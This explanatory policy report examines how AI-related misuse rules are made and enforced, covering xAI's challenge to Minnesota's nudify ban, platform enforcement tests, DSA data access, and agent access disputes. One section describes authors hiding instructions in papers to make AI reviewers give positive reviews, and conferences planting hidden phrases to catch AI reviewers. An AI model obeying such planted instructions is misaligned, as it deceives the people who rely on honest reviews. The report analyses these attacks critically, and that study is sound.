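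xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It accepts that the state may act against fake nudes that people distribute without consent, but argues that this law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. One complaint concerns liability. A company can break the law without knowing about the picture or intending it, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, explains, and good safeguards are no defence. xAI calculated that 100,000 pictures could cost a company $50 billion, according to TechSpot. That figure assumes that a court would impose the maximum for every picture, but a company planning its business can't assume that it wouldn't.

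Minnesota's law also has no exception for consent, so xAI reads it as covering pictures people make of themselves. It takes its list of intimate parts from the state's sexual assault law, which includes the inner thigh and the breast of any human being. That list makes sense in a law about touching people, but when applied to pictures it could cover a man who asks an app to show him shirtless on a beach. The Take It Down Act's narrower definition misses many of Grok's bikini pictures.

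Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt and a critic of Musk, thinks xAI is right that the law is unconstitutional. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) compares it with Minnesota's earlier revenge porn law, which the state's highest court upheld in 2020. That law applied only to people who intentionally shared a private image without consent, and had seven exemptions, including for journalism, medicine and science. The court relied on those limits, and the new law lacks the most important of them. Masnick agrees that people should shun nudify apps and that "norms take time to form", but doubts that an unconstitutional law helps to form them.

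Minnesota replies in its brief that xAI is attacking the whole law before anyone has enforced it, so xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh its legitimate ones. The state also says the company can simply adjust its tool, which xAI had begun to do. *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (MPR News, 2026) reports that the company said it would suspend features for users in Minnesota, and *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) notes that Grok had changed there before the judge ruled. Victims' advocates can fairly count that as a success. It also supports the objection about lawful speech, because switching off a feature for a whole state blocks harmless edits too.

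On 4 September a federal judge, Donovan Frank, refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit. He found that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm, partly because it had waited almost three months to sue. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes him as writing that xAI would have acted faster if it "genuinely feared irreparable harm". The ruling did not depend on whether the law is constitutional. The US Justice Department had filed a statement that took no side on suspending the law but warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

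An appeals court put Minnesota's nudification ban on hold on 2 October, after 62 days in force (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it offers other states no guidance on writing a law that would survive a court challenge.

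xAI also faces lawsuits that don't depend on Minnesota's law. Minnesota's brief lists suits from five children, two Arkansas families and a British member of parliament over pictures users made with Grok. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for these and other claims. xAI has begun suing users who, it says, got round its safeguards.

Minnesota could fix most of what xAI complains about and still regulate the tools. It could exempt pictures that the person in them agreed to, replace the borrowed list of body parts, and excuse companies that take reasonable precautions, as the EU's legislators chose to do. A site that advertises with the slogan "Undress Any Girl You Want" would still be breaking the law, because it could not show a court any precautions. The law would still not reach someone who runs an open-weight model at home. Of the laws described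 here, only those like the UK's, which ban making the picture at all, apply to that person before they share anything.

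## Testing whether a published rule is enforced

X, then called Twitter, had banned sexual deepfakes by December 2021. In 2024 researchers reported 25 deepfakes on the site under that rule, and all 25 were still there three weeks later. Anyone who counted only published rules would have concluded that X had dealt with the problem years earlier.

A company can publish a rule in an afternoon by copying a competitor's wording, but to enforce it, the company may have to build a detector, train moderators and pay people to read reports. Suppose that on 10 June the second of the ten voice-software firms copies the ban that the first firm published nine days earlier, but has nobody looking for cloned voices until the following 1 March. Its customers can keep imitating strangers for those 264 days. Publishing sooner would have lengthened this enforcement delay, because the firm would still have started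 looking in March.

Outsiders can look for such a delay in several ways.

| Method | What the tester does | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test accounts | Breaks the rule harmlessly and waits for a reaction | The company may reasonably ignore a harmless breach |
| Test reports | Reports a planted violation and times the response | Covers only violations that somebody reports |
| Transparency data | Counts the removals and closures a company discloses | Leaves out whatever the company missed |
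| Independent audit | Examines the company's own records and systems | Needs the company's cooperation or a law that compels it |

### A test bot on eight platforms

In *Social Media Bot Policies*, Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues (2024) tried to run an automated account on each of eight platforms: Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Mastodon, Reddit, Threads, TikTok and X. The researchers, most of them at the University of Notre Dame, set up the accounts by hand and then let software log in and post. They checked the posts from 10 June to 31 July 2024, and one stayed up on every platform. They conclude in the abstract that all the platforms "failed to detect and prevent" the bots.

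The study supports only limited conclusions about enforcement. Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, each suspended three accounts before a fourth got through. On Reddit the bot broke no rule, because it posted in a private forum the researchers had created for it. The posts said only "test", with a picture or video where the site required one. The researchers acknowledge that nobody could tell from that word whether AI had written it. The accounts also never replied to other users or liked their posts, so the study didn't test how platforms treat bots that bother people.

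The researchers kept trying on Facebook and Instagram until an account survived. Anyone who does that will eventually succeed unless the platform's detection is perfect, since even a platform that catches nine bots in ten will miss one attempt in ten on average. The number of attempts is therefore more informative than the eventual success, and by that measure Meta did better than X, where the first account survived. But a single account is weak evidence about X, because a platform that catches half of all bots would still miss the first one half the time.

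The study shows that some platforms left rule-breaking accounts alone for seven weeks. LinkedIn's rules banned bots, and the Mastodon server required a bot label that the test account didn't carry.

A harmless test is easier to justify but reveals less. The Zurich team on Reddit got a more informative result, with 21 of its 34 accounts hidden, but did so by deceiving the people who replied to them. Researchers can avoid deceiving anyone by studying bots that other people have released. Radivojevic and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Nasim and colleagues, who identified 849 bots in year-old Twitter data and found that Twitter had suspended only 153 of them, or 18%. This method relies on the researchers' own judgement of which accounts are bots.

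Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the eight-platform test in 2025 or 2026. A new test would be useful because the rules have changed. For example, an unlabelled bot on Reddit would now break a rule.

### Reporting deepfakes to X

The 25 deepfakes that X left up were part of an experiment on reporting. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, used AI to make nude pictures of five women who don't exist. They used face-recognition and image-search services to check that the pictures did not resemble anyone real. Ten new accounts each posted all five pictures, making 50 posts. The researchers then reported 25 of the posts as copyright infringement and 25 as non-consensual nudity.

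| | Copyright reports | Non-consensual nudity reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Images removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | No removals |
| Accounts that posted the images | X temporarily suspended all five | X took no action against any of the five |

The most likely explanation is that different laws apply to the two kinds of report. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects a website from liability for its users' infringing uploads only if the site promptly removes them after a valid notice. Section 230, another US law, protects the site from liability for most other material that users post, whether or not it acts. In 2024 no federal law required X to remove a non-consensual nude. X could therefore lose money in court for ignoring a copyright report, but probably not for ignoring a nudity report. X was clearly able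 to remove such pictures within about a day, since it removed the same five when they were reported for copyright infringement.

The copyright form also asked for a link to the original picture and a legal declaration, while the nudity form asked for official identification. The invented women had none, so paperwork may explain part of the result. X handled the copyright reports in batches, removing all the reported pictures of the same woman within minutes of each other, so the 25 reports are closer to five independent cases. Even so, if the two routes worked equally well, there would be only a 1 in 32 chance of copyright coming out ahead for all five women.

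Copyright complaints are a poor substitute for a working nudity rule. The photographer usually owns the copyright, so many victims can't file one. X also passes the complainant's name and street address to the person who posted the picture, and the victim may be afraid of that person.

Qiwei Li, the lead author, concludes in Hindi's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (2026) that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has put legal pressure behind nudity reports too, by requiring platforms to act on them within 48 hours.

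In the week before that duty began, a journalist checked 16 apps and platforms and found some way to report deepfake nudes on all but one, Apple's App Store (Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*). But X already had a reporting form in 2024, so somebody would need to repeat the experiment to learn whether X now acts on the reports.

### Counting the abuse that remains

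A planted violation shows only how a company treats one case. Researchers can estimate how much abuse remains on a site despite a rule by sampling the site's content and counting the violations.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, tested enforcement in Grok's public replies on X. They collected about 2 million conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026, starting 36 days after X announced its wider restriction on Grok's image editing. Grok produced an image in roughly 50,000 of them. About 3% of those, or 1,500 conversations, contained a sexualised image of a real person made without consent. In 42% of these 1,500 conversations, the user had asked Grok to remove clothing or increase nudity. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals.

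X's restriction had therefore not stopped the abuse, although it may have greatly reduced it. The share was far below the 41% and 65% estimated at the peak, but those counts used different definitions. Fontana and colleagues could not load the images in 1,436 conversations, possibly because X or the users had deleted them. If all those images had been abusive, the share would have been nearly 6%.

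The researchers first used an AI model to sort the conversations, and it flagged 2,643 as abusive. Combining its results with human annotation lowered the estimate to about 1,500. A platform that had punished users based only on the model's labels would have made hundreds of mistakes.

### A detector that flags more people than bots

Such mistakes are common when software searches a huge number of accounts for something rare. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, 1% of which are forbidden bots. Its detector catches 95% of the bots and wrongly flags only 1% of people.

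| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden bots | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People | 990,000 | 98,010,000 | 99,000,000 |
| All accounts | 1,940,000 | 98,060,000 | 100,000,000 |

Slightly more than half of the flagged accounts belong to people. The detector rarely mistakes a person for a bot, but people outnumber bots 99 to 1. If bots made up 10% of accounts, about 9% of flagged accounts would belong to people. If they made up 0.1%, the figure would be 91%. A company therefore can't assume that a detector that works well on one site will be safe to use on another.

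Appeals would correct only some of these errors. If the platform closed every flagged account, and one in ten of the wrongly flagged people appealed and won, 99,000 would get their accounts back and 891,000 would not. The platform could truthfully announce that it had reversed only 5% of its closures, even though 51% were wrong. To find the real error rate, it would have to review a random sample of all closures, including those nobody appealed.

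Adding a second step that checks whether a person is present, as Reddit now does for suspicious accounts, would work much better. Suppose 98% of the flagged people pass, along with 10% of the bots because their owners step in. The platform would then block 855,000 bots and 19,800 people, so only about 2% of the blocked accounts would belong to people. It would still inconvenience 990,000 people, which is tolerable if the check takes a few seconds but much less so if it requires a passport. With these numbers, a flag alone justifies a check but not closing the account.

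Real detectors may do worse than the one in this example. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that standard tests make bot detectors look better than they are by choosing the accounts at random. It proposes testing them on genuine users who post as often as bots do, and sending uncertain cases to human reviewers. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) cites evidence that detectors trained on English perform unevenly across other language groups. An average false-flag rate of 1% could therefore hide a much higher rate among, say, Tamil speakers. The paper adds that researchers have no public, hand-labelled collection of accounts known to be run by language models, so they can't easily test detectors on the newest bots.

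### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

Outsiders need data from the platform to do many of these calculations. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) provides some, including through a public database that tracks platforms' moderation decisions in the EU almost in real time (European Commission, 2025). In the bot example, the database could show the 1.94 million closures, but not the 50,000 missed bots or how many of the closed accounts belonged to people.

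Article 40 of the DSA goes further for very large platforms and search engines, those that at least 10% of the EU's population uses each month. They must let eligible researchers study publicly visible data, such as posts, without undue delay. Since October 2025, researchers who meet stricter conditions have also been able to apply through national regulators for data that the public can't see. The Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of very large services in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company, so they should apply to these three from around the end of the year.

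X's case shows that such a duty can achieve little at first. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) found that X had admitted only 12 researchers between 28 August 2023, when the duty took effect, and 8 May 2024. Under an earlier programme, Twitter had given thousands of academics free access to as many as 10 million posts a month, while the 12 could retrieve 1 million. X's terms also prohibited collecting posts automatically by other means, which researchers need to do to check whether the data X supplies is complete.

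Marsh and Seiling (2026) report in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that X's acceptance rate for data access applications was 4.7% in May 2024, and that X mentioned only three employees who assessed them, all part-time. They add that X had blocked attempts to get data for a study of non-consensual sexualisation by AlgorithmWatch, the research group where Marsh works.

X argued that it had struck a reasonable balance between access and its own legitimate interests when the Commission had given little guidance, and that it had good reasons not to allow indiscriminate automated collection. A company shouldn't let people copy its users' posts in bulk merely because they call themselves researchers, so X has a point. But the DSA already requires researchers to protect the data and to be independent of commercial interests. X was also selling the same level of access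 to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, so concern for users was probably not its main reason for refusing.

The Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers, 830 days after the duty took effect. On 16 July 2026 it accepted X's plan to speed up applications, provide the data free and stop banning eligible researchers from automated collection. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit (European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026)). The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had considered the audit measures insufficient. If X uses all six months, the audit will come nearly three and a half years after the duty began.

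A court could still annul the decision. X and Elon Musk have challenged it at the EU's General Court, and the US government applied in September to support them, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The Commission says it has plenty of evidence and will defend the fine, as Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

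### What a rule-maker should publish

Companies and regulators could spare researchers much of this work by publishing a few figures for each rule.

| Figure | What it shows |
| --- | --- |
| The dates of the rule and of the first action under it | The enforcement delay |
| The number of violations that independent testers planted, and the share caught | How much the company misses |
| The share of reports that led to action within 48 hours, a week and a month | Whether reporting works |
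| The error rate in a random sample of removals and closures, by language | How many innocent people the rule hurts, and which ones |
| The number of appeals, the share that succeeded and the time they took | Whether people can get mistakes corrected |
| The share of posts or accounts that still break the rule, estimated from a random sample | Whether the abuse is becoming rarer |
| The number of researchers who applied for data, the share accepted and the waiting time | Whether outsiders can check the other figures |

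An average removal time can mislead if it counts only the images that were removed. If X had published this average for the 50 test images, it would have been 20.3 hours, well within the 48 hours that US law now allows, even though half of the images never came down. Reporting the share of all complaints resolved by a fixed time avoids this problem. Li and colleagues suggest benchmarks for response times like those for emergency services.

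Details of how a detector works would certainly help people evade a company's rules, but an error rate doesn't reveal what the detector looks for. A company might still object that publishing such figures would help people evade its rules, and a low catch rate might encourage some people to try. Determined spammers, however, can already find out the catch rate by opening accounts.

Small companies can't afford all of this. A voice-software firm with five employees won't sample its enforcement mistakes by language, but it can publish the date of its ban, the date it first closed an account under the ban, and the number it has closed since. Readers would need only the first two dates to spot a firm that copied a competitor's rule in June but didn't start looking for violations until the following March.

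## Matching the mechanism to the misuse

A better usage policy may stop a voice-software firm's customer from misusing its product, but not someone who runs a copied model at home. A new criminal law would be a slow way to deal with the customer. Before drafting a rule, a rule-maker can ask who is able to stop the misuse, whether they can see it, how fast the tactic changes, and whether the rule-maker loses money by enforcing the rule.

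### How the answers point to a mechanism

| Situation | Mechanism that suits it | Example from voice fraud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One company can both see the act and stop it | Platform rule | The firm closes the account of a customer who begs for money in forty voices |
| Several companies could stop it, but each sees only part of it | Shared detection | The ten firms exchange the payment details behind closed accounts |
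| A company could stop it but can't tell what it is dealing with | Technical standard | Cloned speech carries a signal that phone networks can recognise |
| Companies would act, but fear losing customers to rivals that don't | Industry code | All ten firms start asking for the speaker's consent on the same day |
| The company that could stop it profits from it, or no company can stop it | Law | A court fines the firm or jails the caller |

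How quickly a tactic changes mostly affects where to put the detail. If callers change their story every month, a list of known stories belongs in guidance that a firm can rewrite the same week. A statute should describe only the deception, since legislators may not return to it for years.

A firm's financial interests can lead it to enforce rules too little or too much. A firm that earns fees from suspicious customers has a reason not to investigate them, so outsiders should want a law or at least published figures. The European Commission suspected Meta of enforcing a rule too eagerly for its own gain when it shut rival chatbots out of WhatsApp.

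### Hidden instructions in research papers

Scientific conferences ask researchers to review one another's papers, and some reviewers hand the work to a chatbot. An author who expects this can hide an instruction in the paper, in white or microscopic type, that a person won't notice but a chatbot will read. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported such instructions in 17 papers on arXiv, a public archive where researchers post their work. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found one more. Ten of the 18 papers only demanded a positive review. Three gave the chatbot an outline, with four strengths to praise and some trivial weaknesses to mention.

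These instructions can work. Lin cites research in which such manipulation raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, however, the instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked the chatbot for criticism.

Nikkei published its findings on 1 July 2025, according to The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* (2025), and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) added a statement on the practice to its ethics page on 11 July. Under ICML's *Publication Ethics*, hiding an instruction is scientific misconduct if the author means it to win a favourable review from a language model.

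Recognizing the trick took much longer than those ten days. Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* mentions one such paper posted in December 2024, at least six months before the Nikkei story. Conferences keep submissions private, so outsiders could find the trick only where authors had left it in a public copy.

Reviewers who used chatbots were already breaking a rule, because ICML had forbidden them to produce their 2025 reviews with language models. It was less clear whether authors who put instructions to chatbots in their papers were breaking one too. ICML's older text banned fraud and knowingly inaccurate statements, but an instruction to a chatbot is not really a statement about the research. The text also told reviewers to judge papers only on their contents, so the authors' trick violated the purpose of the old rules more clearly than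 their wording.

One co-author, a professor at Waseda University in Japan, told Nikkei Asia that the hidden text was meant to counter "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Lin replies that a real trap would ask for something useless to the author, such as a review of a different paper. ICML also allowed hidden text meant only to detect AI use. It compared the authors' excuse to that of someone who offers a reviewer a bribe. Offering the bribe is misconduct even though reviewers aren't supposed to take it.

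ICML found hidden instructions in a handful of accepted papers but did not reject them. The organisers judged rejection too severe because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel. That seems fair to the authors, who had no explicit rule to follow when they submitted.

The current rules are harsher. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt to manipulate language models through a paper and allows the conference to reject every submission by the same author, whether or not all the co-authors knew. Suppose a student hides an instruction in a paper written with a professor, who has five other papers under review with other students. ICML could reject all six, even though the other students knew nothing about the hidden instruction.

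Hidden instructions in submitted papers are a good case for a platform rule. ICML holds every file, can reject any of them and loses little money by rejecting one. It can also automate much of the search. Lin suggests software that compares the text stored in a file with the text visible on the page, since any difference may be a hidden instruction. ICML collects the names of people who break its ethics rules and may share them with other conferences and journals that ask. This could stop an offender from trying the same thing elsewhere, but a researcher listed by mistake might be penalized at several conferences.

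### Traps for reviewers

A conference can't easily tell whether a reviewer has used a chatbot. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML tried to detect this for its 2026 conference. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the file telling any language model to include both in its review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review that contained the right pair almost certainly came from a model that had read the file.

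ICML's organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed to use no AI. The rate among everyone who had agreed to this must be higher than 1%, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use some AI. ICML expects many authors to review in return for having their own work considered, and it rejected 497 papers tied to 398 of the flagged reviewers.

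The trap was much less likely than an ordinary bot detector to produce false accusations. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000. But it mostly caught careless reviewers. A reviewer could defeat it by rewording the chatbot's text, and the method was publicly known for almost the whole review period.

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, tried a similar trap in 2026 and confused some honest reviewers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, initially rejected a paper, believing that its authors had planted the instruction. Auer withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise anyone, but any who didn't mention it might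 still have marked down an innocent author.

Authors can also influence an AI reviewer in subtler ways. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. Scanning for white text won't detect this, and a conference can hardly forbid authors to improve their prose, but it can reduce the benefit. According to Lin, the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence began giving every paper an AI-written review with no score, alongside the human reviews. Authors gain much less by tailoring a paper to that system than to a chatbot secretly used in place of a human reviewer.

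### AI agents on other companies' websites

Website owners have used robots.txt files to ask automated programs to stay away since 1994, when the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed the convention. The owner puts a text file on the site that lists which programs should avoid which pages. The file can't block a program that ignores it, and the formal standard, published in 2022, states that its rules are not a form of access authorisation. The convention was also designed for crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, so the developer of an AI agent can argue that it doesn't apply to an agent buying one pair of shoes for one person.

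A site has to recognise agents before it can apply any rule to them. A browser normally sends a *user-agent string*, a line of text that names the software, but any program can send a false name. In newer proposals such as Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its requests with a private key, and the website checks the signature against a public key published by the agent's operator. A fraudster can't forge another operator's signature but can send none, much as the owner of a deceptive social media bot can leave off the label. A signature shows only who runs an agent, so the site still has to decide whether to trust that operator.

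Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company, was largely about whether an AI agent should identify itself. In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a customer asks for something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives directions for navigating the site. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string that would have revealed the agent and let Amazon block it.

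Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted an order against Perplexity because Amazon had not authorised its AI agent's access to Amazon's site, regardless of what Amazon's customers had agreed to (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

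An appeals court cancelled the order on 4 August. Smith (2026) reasoned in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the federal law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. In the judge's view, the customer accesses Amazon, because the Assistant is only a tool and Perplexity's own servers never contact Amazon's. The judge also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

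It is hard to tell how much Amazon wanted to stop abuse and how much it wanted to protect its business. A shopping agent creates risks because it works inside an account with stored payment details, and a seller could perhaps hide instructions in a product listing, much as authors hid them in papers. But Amazon gave the court only weak evidence of harm. It claimed in its declarations that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. Only one of its expert's security examples involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Amazon had launched its own AI agents in 2025, and it sells advertising that an agent may never look at.

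Outsiders could learn more about why a website restricts agents from the conditions it sets. If Amazon admitted any agent that identified itself and passed a security test, and held its own agents to the same test, its rule would look like protection against abuse. The security argument would be much less convincing if Amazon refused every outside agent, however safe. Because sites can use an agent's signature to block rivals as well as fraudsters, an identification standard needs some limit on how sites use it, perhaps through competition law. Without such a limit, honest developers have a good reason not to identify their agents.

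Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. Under the court order, Perplexity would have lost business, but if Amazon closes the account of a customer who shops with an agent, Amazon loses that customer's spending. Amazon will therefore probably close an account only when it thinks the agent causes real trouble.

### Open-weight models and resold access

Someone who downloads an open-weight model has no account for its developer to close. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. According to the NCSC, as described in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were combining software that steers AI agents through an attack with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell access to models without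 permission. Security professionals had built the software to test their own or their clients' defences.

Platform rules can still partly address resold access, because the requests reach a developer. As with a stolen API key, the developer can cut off the traffic once it notices who is sending it, and shared warnings about resellers would help. But others have to act against attacks that run on open-weight models.

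| Who can act | What they can do | What limits them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosting companies | Suspend rented computers that send attacks | Attackers can use their own machines or hijack other people's |
| Distributors of models and attack software | Remove downloads and close uploaders' accounts | Copies stay in circulation, and defenders use the same software |
| Possible victims | Repair known flaws and remove forgotten passwords and keys | Some have little money or few technical staff |
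| Police and courts | Prosecute attackers and resellers | Many attackers live abroad or work for a state |

The NCSC described the attacks as noisy, meaning easy to detect, so hosting companies can act on suspicious traffic or a victim's complaint without reading what a customer's model writes. But a company loses a paying customer each time it acts. If many hosts chose not to act for that reason, a law could require them to answer complaints by a deadline, as the Take It Down Act does for intimate images.

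Removing the attack software would achieve less. A tool called Artex attracted the most attention in November, but the NCSC named five others and said that "different tools come and go". A ban on Artex might be out of date within months, and it would also stop people from using the tool to find weaknesses before criminals do.

Security weaknesses change much more slowly than the tools used to attack them. None of the weaknesses these attackers exploited was new, and the NCSC thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The victims' defences are therefore the best place to start, although the NCSC may have missed quieter attacks that would have been harder to prevent.

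Defenders also have less time than they used to. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December the NCSC advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. Large companies may manage that, but a small clinic probably can't without help from its software supplier. Governments could require suppliers to install urgent fixes automatically, so that many clinics would get them at once.

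Criminal law already covers the attackers, though arrests usually come long after the damage. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits unauthorised access whether a person or a program carries it out. It also prohibits supplying tools that the supplier believes are likely to be used for such crimes. The Perplexity ruling may even help American prosecutors, since a hacker would struggle to blame an AI agent if the law treats the agent as the hacker's tool.

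### When a quick rule is wrong

The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is hard to control once it is established, but a rule-maker who acts before then has few cases to learn from and may get the rule wrong. The first order against Perplexity is an example. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, calls the district court's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the hacking law to AI agents. The order stood for 148 days but did little damage because the appeals court suspended it while considering the case. A small developer without Perplexity's lawyers might have given up. Defenders of fast rules usually propose safeguards against such mistakes, but some work better than others.

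A trial period limits the harm of a bad rule and can produce evidence about it. In 2026, ICML in effect ran two rules at once, banning AI for some reviewers and allowing limited use for others. But it never assigned the ban to anyone who strongly preferred to use AI, so if reviews under the ban turned out better, the difference might come from the reviewers rather than the ban. Offenders can also distort trials of rules against deliberate abuse by waiting for the trial to end or going elsewhere. If one voice-software firm tests a ban for three months, fraudsters can move to another firm, which makes the ban look more effective than it is.

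An expiry date forces lawmakers to decide whether to keep a rule, and they often keep it. When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It extended them briefly, then made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. An expiry date can also end a rule that people still want, as happened when the US law on sharing information about cyber threats lapsed for about six weeks in 2025. Expiry suits a rule that restricts something useful, such as a ban on all shopping agents, because the people it restricts will argue against renewal. It makes little sense for a ban on voice fraud, which restricts nothing useful.

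Scheduled reviews avoid sudden gaps, but they may not finish promptly. The FTC opened a review of its children's privacy rule in July 2019, years ahead of schedule, because technology was changing so fast, but it didn't approve the revised rule until January 2025. A fixed schedule can also cause delay if a company saves up its changes for the next review, as yearly usage-policy updates show. Combining a fixed date with a trigger, such as the tenth successful appeal or the first documented way around the rule, would be better.

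Public change logs take almost no effort to keep. ICML dated its statement on hidden instructions, so anyone can work out that it took ten days, and it has marked the old ethics page as superseded. When Agarwal and colleagues found that they had misstated how many reviewers lost papers, they explained the correction at the bottom of their post. A log helps critics notice changes that a company might prefer not to advertise, though it doesn't make anyone fix a bad rule. For example, ICML's 2025 statement allowed hidden text that only detects AI reviewers. The current rule omits that permission, so an author who sets such a trap today may be taking a risk.

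None of these safeguards helps someone the rule-maker has already punished by mistake, so the first penalties under a new rule should be easy to reverse. A conference can hold a suspicious paper for a week while its authors explain themselves, and a platform can limit an account before closing it. Heavier penalties can wait until the rule-maker has checked a sample of its early decisions and knows how many were wrong.
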